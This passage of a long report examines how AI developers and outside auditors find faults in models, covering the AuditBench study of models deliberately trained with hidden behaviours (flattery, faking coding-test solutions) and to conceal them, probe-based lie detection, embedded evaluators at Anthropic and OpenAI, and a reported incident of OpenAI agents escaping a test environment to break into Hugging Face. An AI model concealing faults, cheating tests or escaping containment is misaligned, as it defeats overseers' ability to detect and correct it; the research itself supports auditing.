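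Williams and Scurrell argue this but do not measure what internal testers miss. Their paper relies largely on public reports of harm, which would not include harms that testers prevented. An outside panel of adult engineers would have the same blind spot they describe, which is why they want panels to include child psychologists and experts on ageing. A developer could hire those specialists too. Williams and Scurrell belonged to OpenAI's network of outside testers, so they know the work but may also be inclined to value it.

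### Pressure on people who find problems

Testing often comes too late for a team to change much. Eleven of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed said red teaming began after the software had been built, and four said it sometimes came just before release. By then, fixing a problem in the basic design can mean expensive rework and a delayed launch.

One tester recalled that by the fifth day of an exercise, a manager was hinting that the testers should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Another tester's team broke into an AI weather-prediction system and paused its sensors. Leaders at first liked the team's fabricated disaster reports enough to consider using them in social media promotion, but later ordered the team to stop the attacks, which had exposed a flaw the defenders could not fix. Both accounts come only from the testers and concern security testing rather than a faulty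 objective.

These two testers worked for outsourcing firms, so they are outsiders by the definition used here. Their accounts are better evidence that a paying organisation can put pressure on testers than that employees are worse at testing.

Employees may also put their careers at risk by raising concerns. Ren and colleagues summarise a 2023 study by Sanna Ali and others, which found that launch deadlines, a demand for metrics and frequent reorganisations made ethical concerns hard to pursue. Raising them could also put workers at personal risk, particularly those from marginalised backgrounds. Deng and colleagues describe responsible-AI jobs as often insecure, and report pushback from leaders when the work costs money or delays a launch. This evidence is mostly interviewees' reports, so it doesn't show how often employees suffer for speaking up, which the research on corporate fraud could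 at least estimate.

A company may also decide that it doesn't need to fix everything its testers find. An engineer at a Chinese e-commerce company told Ren and colleagues that the firm would "aim to be the second least" compliant on AI safety, since regulators were unlikely to single it out. That supports the incentive explanation, because better testing would not help much at a company that wanted only to avoid being the worst.

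### Faults that teams caught themselves

Guerdan and colleagues' interviews also include faults that developers found and dealt with. One health-care team built a model to flag patients at risk of coeliac disease, and it predicted test results well. Then a data scientist realised that only patients who had already looked ill to a doctor had been tested, whereas the clinic planned to use the model on everyone. The team could not find a workaround and dropped the project. An outsider who saw only the accuracy figures would have had no reason to object.

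Another participant ran a team that built software to score school essays from one to six. The team first chose its model using a standard measure of agreement with human graders, which penalises errors by the square of their size. A model that can't tell whether an essay deserves a 4 or a 6 can limit its penalty by guessing 5. The most accurate model almost never gave a 6, even though some students would submit 30 to 60 attempts trying to get one. The team switched to a measure that balanced accuracy against giving students some chance of the top mark. To check the labels, it also printed out essays and asked employees who had been teachers to explain the scores.

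A third team, working on animal health, revised its disease definitions with a vet 20 to 30 times, using clinical notes to find mislabelled animals. A fourth used pupils' performance in an early lesson as a proxy for reading ability and checked it against a second measure, test scores from the small fraction of schools that supplied them.

Unlike most outsiders, these developers knew how the data had been produced, could ask colleagues about individual cases, and could change the label or cancel the project. Readers know about their work only because researchers interviewed them and withheld their names, which fits the selection account. But examples from 15 volunteers can't show what share of faults developers catch.

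In studies published since 2023, Deng and colleagues found more teams with regular procedures for fairness testing and more that consider bias while formulating the problem. Some recruit users to test products or build internal databases of failures that users report, though they usually involve users only after settling the main features. Deng and colleagues recommend making these checks part of ordinary product reviews and launch decisions, and making named people responsible for the results. Practitioners report that such practices help, but the 161 papers include only two controlled experiments, so there is little evidence of how many more faults these practices catch.

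### The missing comparison with outsiders

The people who agree to interviews may not be typical. Guerdan and colleagues recruited through their own professional networks. Ren and colleagues advertised on social and professional platforms and asked participants to suggest others. People who have a frustrating experience to describe, or who are proud of how carefully they work, may be especially willing to take part.

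The research also covers some developers much better than others. Only nine of the 161 papers in the review included participants from Asia. Most of the reviewed papers studied predictive systems rather than generative AI. Deng and colleagues suggest that future researchers study companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

A more basic weakness of self-report is that people can't describe a fault they never noticed, so interviews have much the same gap as leaked memos. Fieldwork can partly fill it, because an observer may notice a question that nobody on the team is asking, as happened at CarCorp.

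None of these studies compared what an inside team and an outside team found in the same system. Outsiders also have habits and blind spots, such as academic auditors' heavy focus on Google Search. A fair comparison would require giving both teams a system with a known fault and varying their access and pay separately.

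## Experiments on auditors' pay and access

In an experiment, researchers can put similar auditors under different conditions and compare what they report. Economists have varied the pay of pollution auditors in India, and computer scientists have varied the tools, access and computing power of automated auditors of AI. In each case the researchers knew the right answer or could measure it, so they could count what the auditors missed.

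### Paying pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its dirtier plants to commission a private environmental audit every year. The auditors visit in three seasons, sample the waste water and boiler gases, and send their readings to the state regulator. Under the original scheme, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The regulator could decertify an auditor for filing false reports, but judging by the fees, this threat probably did little. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the area, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably reporting readings they had never taken.

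Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that changed these terms. Working with the regulator, they took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed about half of them under new rules, which had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could not shop around for a lenient one.
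2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

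Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors, so the researchers had a second measure of pollution for both groups. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the rechecks were over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to comply but not so low as to look suspicious. Only 19% of the rechecks fell in that range.

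Under the old rules, auditors reported that 85% of their readings across all pollutants were within the limit, but only 56% of the rechecks were. About 29% of audit readings therefore falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors from the same firm were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. Each firm had the same expertise in both places, so a lack of skill can't explain the false reports. The auditors were also outsiders in both places, so working for a separate company did not make them honest when the plant chose and paid them.

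About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. The fall was mostly in water pollution and almost entirely at the dirtiest plants. A few extreme readings at plants under the old rules enlarged the estimate. It dropped to 0.11 when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, though they had reason to think the extreme readings were genuine.

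The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. Fewer than 10% of plants only slightly over a limit received a closure notice or lost their electricity, compared with more than 70% of those at over ten times the limit. Accurate audits led plants to clean up mainly where the regulator was likely to act on the results. Facebook's data scientists also produced accurate warnings about its ranking, but nobody outside the company could use them to force a change.

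Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package because they had too few plants to test each part separately. They argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor could collect a higher fee without doing more work if nobody rechecked the readings. With rechecks alone, auditors who hoped for the plant's business next year would still have a reason to be lenient. There is weaker evidence that paying for accuracy had an additional effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. But the bonus started at all those plants at the same time, so something else that changed that season could have contributed.

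Gujarat later adopted part of the package. J-PAL, a research centre with which all four economists are affiliated, reported in *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* that the state's new guidelines required random assignment and rechecks. Its case study, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, explains that software has assigned auditors across the state since 2015, so neither the auditors nor the regulator can choose who audits a plant.

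The experiment is good evidence that the terms auditors work under can change what they report, which fits the record of auditors losing clients after exposing corporate fraud. It is weaker evidence about discovering faulty proxies, because a pollution auditor knows which chemicals to measure and what the limits are, while someone looking for a misspecified objective may not know what to test. Paying for accuracy could make matters worse if the recheck used the wrong measure. For example, an auditor of the health-cost algorithm could have earned a full bonus by confirming that it predicted spending correctly.

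### Planted behaviours in AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent audit a deliberately altered language model to find out what was wrong with it. The agent had no fee to protect or client to please, so the experiment isolates the effect of audit methods.

The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each copy had one of 14 hidden behaviours. Several resemble what a faulty reward might produce, such as flattering users, agreeing with their mistakes, or faking a solution to an impossible programming problem by writing code that contains the answers its tests expect. Others were more unusual, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

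The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained one set of models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other set on 40,000 invented documents describing how PRISM-4 behaved. Many of the models disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them again to conceal it. They trained some only on examples of discreet answers, and also penalised others for disclosing the behaviour. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of secrecy training made 56 models.

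The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target and change the target's standing instructions, and in most tests it also had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), it had to list ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another model marked the investigation as a success if any of the ten was right. The researchers ran 16 investigations of each target with each set of tools.

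This scoring is generous because an investigator could make nine false accusations and still succeed. All 56 models also had a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often the agent would accuse a model without one.

| What the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many generated prompts that the target continued as plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many generated contexts in which the target wrote the user's next message | 53.2% |
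| Chat, plus many generated prompts with the start of the target's answer already written | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a tool that pushed the target's internal signals towards honesty | 22.3% |

For the three best tools, a second model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and collected the answers. When the investigator wrote its own prompts for the same three techniques, it succeeded in about 35% of investigations, no better than with ordinary chat. Most of the gain therefore came from trying many different prompts. None of these techniques requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders could use them too, although an ordinary chat window doesn't let users write the start of the model's answer or turn off the chat format.

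The internals tools helped much less. Some listed concepts that appeared active inside the target, one described the target's internal signals in words, and two altered those signals to encourage honesty or confession. On models that had learned from documents and had the milder secrecy training, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with an internals tool. On those that had learned from conversations, it stayed at about 34%. On models penalised in training for confessing, adding an internals tool reduced success by nearly four percentage points. Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, says in its summary that such tools help "primarily on easier targets".

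The best tool worked much better on easy targets, succeeding in 86.6% of investigations of models that had learned from documents and had the milder secrecy training. On models that had learned from conversations and been penalised for confessing, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

It is unclear which of these groups most resembles a model with a faulty reward. Developers do not normally train a model to hide such a fault. GPT-4o flattered users openly, and the AuditBench agent reliably found flattery using only ordinary chat. Better detection tools would add little for a fault this visible, and the harder problem is getting someone to act on it.

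### When evidence doesn't help the investigator

Some AuditBench tools produced good evidence but did not help the investigator reach the right answer. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

The agent never asked the target to continue plain text in two-thirds of the investigations where it had this useful tool but had to write the prompts itself. When it could write the start of the target's answer, it tended to waste the chance by choosing openings the target would probably have used anyway. Generating the prompts automatically fixed much of this.

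Other tools distracted the agent. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of them used their questions to test ideas from the summaries. The summaries helped with some behaviours, such as deferring to users, which the agent identified in 41 of 64 investigations, up from 17. But it identified concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, down from 60. The honesty tool created false leads because targets often confessed to faults they didn't have when it was used.

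The agent also sometimes had the right evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. One internals tool showed concepts related to programming contests in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code. The Petri summaries directly described another model becoming much more cheerful as a conversation went on, but the agent mistook this for sycophancy.

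In one success, the planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when a user discussed specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent found it in one of 16 investigations of the relevant easy model. A tool that displayed concepts related to regulation raised this to eight. Generated prompts raised it to 15 without giving the agent access to the model's internals.

A human expert or a better investigator than Haiku 4.5 might use the same tools more effectively, so the results partly reflect Haiku 4.5's limitations.

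### Trading access for queries and computing power

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks, which they call probes, to act as auditors. The researchers varied the probes' access to the audited model, the number of queries, and the size of the probe, which was their measure of computing power. They ran each combination 64 times. At the lowest level of access, a probe received only the model's answer. Higher levels added the scores or probabilities behind the answer, and then the model's hidden layers, the intermediate stages of its calculation, starting with the one nearest the output.

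They then drew lines through combinations that performed equally well, like contour lines on a map. If one line connects an auditor with deep access and few queries to one with little access and many queries, access and queries can substitute for each other. If more access never improves the auditor's performance, it is not worth bargaining for in that kind of audit.

In their test of lie detection, four language models of up to 72 billion parameters judged whether statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instructions. The table gives approximate average AUCs, where 50% is chance.

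| | 100 replies | 3,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | 73% | 90% |
| One hidden layer | 92% | 98% |

An auditor without access to the hidden layers could almost make up for it by collecting 30 times as many replies. Each further layer added a point or less, so access to all the layers helped little more than access to one. These results are averages, and the models differed. From the text alone, the AUC was 78% for Mistral's model and 91% for Google's Gemma, so a rule about access based on one model might not suit another.

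For measuring a fairness gap, queries and computing power mattered more than access. The gap here is

fairness gap = | average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B |

and both averages come from the model's outputs. An auditor who simply counts answers mostly needs more of them. If about half of each group gets a "yes" and the auditor splits n queries equally between the groups, the typical sampling error in the measured difference is about 1/√n. That is 0.10 with 100 queries and 0.01 with 10,000, and looking at hidden layers is a roundabout way to reduce it.

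The experiment used 1,650 small classifiers and synthetic data. With reasonably large probes, increasing the number of queries from four to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Using a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

Access mattered most for detecting manipulated answers. In this task, a dishonest developer receives the auditor's query but returns the model's response to a different input. A probe given only the yes-or-no answer scored 50%, no better than chance, regardless of its size or the number of queries, because a "yes" from the wrong input looks the same as a genuine one. On average, access to the model's raw score added eight points to the AUC, the hidden layer nearest the output added six, and the layer nearest the input added another five. The hidden layers retain traces of the input that produced them, so the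 probe can detect a mismatch with the query. More queries helped only up to about 100 per model.

More resources did not always help when the task changed. Probes with full access and the most data averaged 99% on the kind of lie they had trained on, but 67% on other kinds. For two of the models, results were close to chance when the model was under pressure and chose a different answer from its usual one. More access or data sometimes made these results worse, probably because the probe had learned details specific to its training examples. An auditor looking for an unfamiliar fault may face the same problem.

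These results come from three tasks, two of which used tiny models, and a better audit method might achieve more with the same resources. They show that there is no single answer to how much access an auditor needs, but they don't give an exchange rate that a regulator could write into a rule.

### When a view of the internals adds information

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why the results differ. The researchers trained 720 small models to make decisions by hidden rules. For example, a model might agree to break a safety policy only if oversight was low, logging was off and the estimated risk was above 70. Some models were trained to state their real rule, some to state a false one, and some were not trained to explain themselves. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others.

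When models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any tool that read their internals. When explanations were missing or false, tools that measured how strongly each input influenced the decision improved accuracy by three to five points. Other tools, including two kinds that AuditBench also tested, gave no reliable benefit. They mostly showed what information the model had received, which the agent could already see, rather than which parts of it had affected the decision.

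Zhong and colleagues also derive a limit on how much such a tool can help an auditor who makes the best possible use of it:

0 ≤ gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

I is the information the tool adds about the model's next decision, beyond what the auditor can learn from the new input, past answers and any explanation. If I is zero, the tool can't help. If I is 0.005 in natural units, the tool can raise accuracy by at most five percentage points.

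The same idea fits the results of Goyal and colleagues. Hidden layers add little when the auditor is looking for a fairness gap, because the outputs already contain nearly everything the auditor needs. They add a lot when a yes-or-no answer has been swapped, since the output then contains almost nothing useful. The zero on the left applies only to an ideal auditor, who can ignore information that doesn't help. The AuditBench agent could not always ignore it, so an extra tool could make the agent less successful.

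Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier contest to find the hidden objective of a model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models. A team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams succeeded. The contest supports giving auditors more access, though the evidence is limited because only one team lacked deeper access. It also doesn't show which kind of access auditors need, since the other teams may have benefited more from the training data than from examining the model's internals.

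### Planted faults and natural ones

Researchers plant faults so that they know the right answer, but a planted fault may be unusually easy to find. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) made this the main question of *The Model Organism Lottery*. They used seven methods to train small models to have harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often.

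How well the tools for examining a model's internals worked depended heavily on the training method. They often did worse when the researchers blended the quirk into a normal stage of training, which is probably closer to how accidental faults arise. They usually did much worse when a model learned the quirk from another model's answers. OpenAI's creature words may have persisted through a similar reuse of a model's answers. The models tested had only about a billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in larger models.

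Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied models without planting faults in them. An AI agent looked for odd behaviour in the models' answers to prompts, mostly from real users, then edited the prompts to find out what caused it. In one case, Google's Gemma misread a line of code that picked a random number, giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30. The original names had apparently caused the error.

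Karvonen and colleagues then asked a second agent to predict whether particular edits would change a model's behaviour. The agent did no better with any of three tools for inspecting the model's internals than from the conversation alone. Weakness alone doesn't explain this, because the agent was Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model than the AuditBench investigator, and agents from OpenAI and Google also did no better with the tools.

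The researchers suggest that a planted quirk often shows up inside a model as a concept unrelated to the prompt, such as a secret word. An ordinary mistake, by contrast, usually starts with something in the prompt. A tool may detect both a misleading name and the wrong answer inside the model without showing that the name caused the answer. One tool's output explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of the cases where an edit changed the behaviour.

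Outsiders can still look for such causes, because the agent had originally found them by editing prompts and comparing answers. Anyone who can query a model can do that, and each investigation cost about $1 to $2. But Karvonen and colleagues tested only behaviours that such edits could explain, and they did not allow tools that alter a model's internals. Internals tools might still be valuable where no edit can settle the question, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test.

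Auditors also can't find out which part of the training produced a behaviour by editing prompts. OpenAI needed reward scores to do that for its goblins. The auditors in AuditBench and in the experiment by Goyal and colleagues had no reward signals, so neither study measures how much that kind of access would help. Both studies used automated auditors, so they can't show whether a developer's employees would do better or worse than outsiders with the same tools. To answer both questions, researchers could train a model on a reward with a known flaw, recruit teams from inside and outside the developer, and give the reward scores to only some teams in each group.

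## Outside evaluation of the objectives of frontier models

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic wanted outsiders to check its judgements about risk, and OpenAI's first projects mostly concern whether its models deceive people or evade safeguards. Neither company's main aim was to catch faulty reward signals, but these evaluators might see training outputs and reward scores, which no outsider had access to when ChatGPT began flattering its users.

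*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026), from the research institute GovAI, reports that outsiders had until then mostly tested frontier models through external interfaces before launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) objects to this approach because a company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it, many risks depend on the procedures around a model, and a model may recognise a test. Apollo, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, stands to benefit from this argument. When the paper came out, Apollo was already preparing to become an embedded evaluator. It announced a pilot with OpenAI seven weeks later, and it offers a monitoring product.

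The argument still holds for reward signals, because the reward has already shaped a model by the time its final version exists. OpenAI, for example, traced the creature words to their source too late to keep them out of GPT-5.5.

### METR's access at Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, citing the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. On 15 October the company announced that six people from METR had started. It gave them equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026).

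METR will publish its results. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) notes that Anthropic cannot veto them but can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that some details of the company's safety work could help malicious actors and that others, such as its computing and training information, are commercially sensitive. Anthropic wants evaluators to see those details and give the public reasoned conclusions about them.

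Anthropic itself chose METR. Its criteria include expertise and independence, and it says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. Developers have given METR access and tokens, which it uses in evaluations and research. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. With that much funding, METR can probably risk displeasing a developer, but it still needs Anthropic's permission to assess the company from the inside.

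Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small and Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. He also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. He thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the standards for accountants. He wrote a month before Anthropic announced its terms, and the lack of a veto addresses part of his complaint. It does not address his point that Anthropic could revoke METR's authority, which a bank cannot do to its supervisors.

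Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, which get less access and more limited rights to publish. Even METR had weaker terms until recently. Its October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and the right to make redactions, but used neither.

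### A correction to Anthropic's risk report

METR's most important finding at Anthropic so far concerns how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this, which Cotra (2026) summarises in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause.

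Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but still short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

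The public wording was arithmetically correct, but it hid how close the estimate was to 2. Suppose, for illustration, that the estimate of 1.97 had a standard error of 0.2 and was as likely to be too high as too low. The chance that the true figure exceeded 2 would be about 44%. If Anthropic was right that the estimate ran high, and the best guess was 1.8, the chance would still be 16%.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. So the published report understated the acceleration, and METR, an outside evaluator, corrected it.

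Anthropic already had the numbers and acknowledged the uncertainty in its private report, so neither missing data nor a blind spot explains the gap. The public had no one who had read both versions and was free to compare them. The case resembles Facebook's memos more than the health-cost algorithm, although it concerns a company's account of risk rather than a faulty objective.

Readers still have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Jurkovic and colleagues saw far less and published without redactions. Deeper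 access may improve an evaluator's judgement but make it harder for readers to check.

In the week METR published, Anthropic said in a filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the project, thought Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR's work may have prompted the amendment, or Anthropic might have made it anyway.

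### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised employee-like access in September too, but the programme OpenAI announced on 16 November is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces the company's description of what each will do.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it may see |
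|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training encourages models to subvert oversight, and whether anyone would detect it | Selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, records of training interventions, monitoring systems, some researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints, training and test outputs, and monitoring records from that run |
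| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts, safety documents |
| Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings | Training runs, to help monitor and debug them | Model internals |

OpenAI chose all four. It can redact confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication. The fullest published terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce accepts no payment for its six-week pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve the participating staff, and it decides on requests for more access. Transluce will disclose which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can't publish results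 about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its complete findings.

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. It is less clear who is paying Apollo and Goodfire. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

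Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors' scopes are very narrow, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Transluce agrees that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It added that they can ask to speak to employees whom it has not approved in advance. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and considers the partners credible, but regards it as a retreat from Altman's promise.

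The rules on using what staff say in conversation could matter a lot for finding a bad reward. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's testers had only a sense that the model "felt" slightly off. An assessor who heard this in conversation would have a good lead but would need data to publish it.

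Employees may also be wary of talking. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI fired safety staff involved in investigating a serious security breach. The reasons are in dispute, and both sides have published their accounts.

OpenAI had set much tighter terms for the only outside inquiry into that breach, in which its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers from METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information. They also depended on OpenAI for an estimated $400,000 of credits for its models. Perrigo (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Models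 Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that the researchers warned this reliance could weaken the investigation. The inquiry took 18 working days in total across the three researchers, while Apollo's pilot could take about 500.

Outside testers can find problems even with brief access if their task is clear. In 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, and another did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood. METR says the testers found new vulnerabilities in both cases. They knew what the monitors were supposed to catch, but someone looking for an unknown fault in a reward has no such guide.

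### How far the terms address the four explanations

These agreements help most with access. METR's staff at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI can see things that an academic with only a chatbot account can't. But the developer still sets the limits of that access, and assessors can't ask for a dataset they don't know exists.

They do less about incentives. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors became more honest when plants no longer chose or paid them and when somebody rechecked their readings. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own assessors, and neither has announced that a second team will repeat the work. Transluce refuses payment, but the need for access may still influence an evaluator somewhat as a fee would. Transluce hopes for broader access to OpenAI in early 2027, and OpenAI can decide how much to grant after reading the first report.

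Some outsiders are more likely than others to share a developer's blind spots. METR's social ties to developers matter even if everyone is honest, because people who share a profession and an office may share assumptions about what is worth testing. Four assessors should miss less than one would. Transluce also researches child safety, so its staff might notice how a chatbot affects a lonely teenager, but its pilot covers only OpenAI's alignment tests.

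Transluce's pilot is the most promising on audit methods. It will examine whether OpenAI's tests measure the behaviour they are meant to measure, which can expose circular validation. METR will set its own priorities within the training run it studies, so it need not repeat OpenAI's own checks.

Regular reports from embedded evaluators could also help with the selection problem. If evaluators listed everything they examined, including the rewards that looked sound, researchers would begin to have a total to compare the failures against, which incident databases lack. Redactions and the ban on publishing about internal models would leave that total incomplete.

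### Proposals for stronger terms

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed a more ambitious system in January 2026, before either company had made its promise. It has four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second level, which the proposal recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors would see more non-public information and examine the company as a whole. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues concede that nobody can yet carry out an audit at the top two levels.

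Two of their recommendations apply directly to faulty proxies. They want auditors to define their own measures instead of only validating the company's, so that an auditor of a chatbot would not have to judge answers by thumbs-up ratings. They also include addiction and self-harm among the risks that audits should cover. To protect independence, they call for terms that stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors, cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and a body to oversee the auditors. They also recommend exploring payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

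GovAI's researchers sort the choices in designing an outside evaluation into seven questions: scope, information gathering, duration, timing, terms of engagement, disclosure and escalation. They recommend continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every quarter. OpenAI's pilots, at six weeks and four months, fall short of that. GovAI's priorities are monitoring a developer's internal AI agents, restricting what those agents can do, and checking that models are aligned. An evaluator could cover the first two thoroughly without examining what ChatGPT's reward favours.

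More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have the same access as a developer's highly privileged employees, full editorial control, protection from retaliation, and funding that continues after an unflattering report. Evaluators should have no other significant business with the company, and several organisations with different expertise should take part. The signatories would allow redactions only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests such as security and privacy. OpenAI's right to request redactions of "other non-public information" from Transluce looks broader.

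Many supporters of these proposals would benefit from them. The January paper's contributors include people from METR, Apollo and Transluce, and the letter's signatories include Transluce's chief executive. Their interest doesn't make the conditions wrong, and several of the conditions would restrict evaluators as well as developers.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how outside evaluators' access can lead to useful results. In the experiments on automated auditors, extra tools often failed to help and sometimes distracted the investigator, which gives some reason for concern. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, has likewise argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation work.

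### What it would take to find a bad reward signal before release

Five kinds of information would help an outsider catch something like the GPT-4o update before launch. The table shows which of them appear in the published descriptions of three of OpenAI's agreements.

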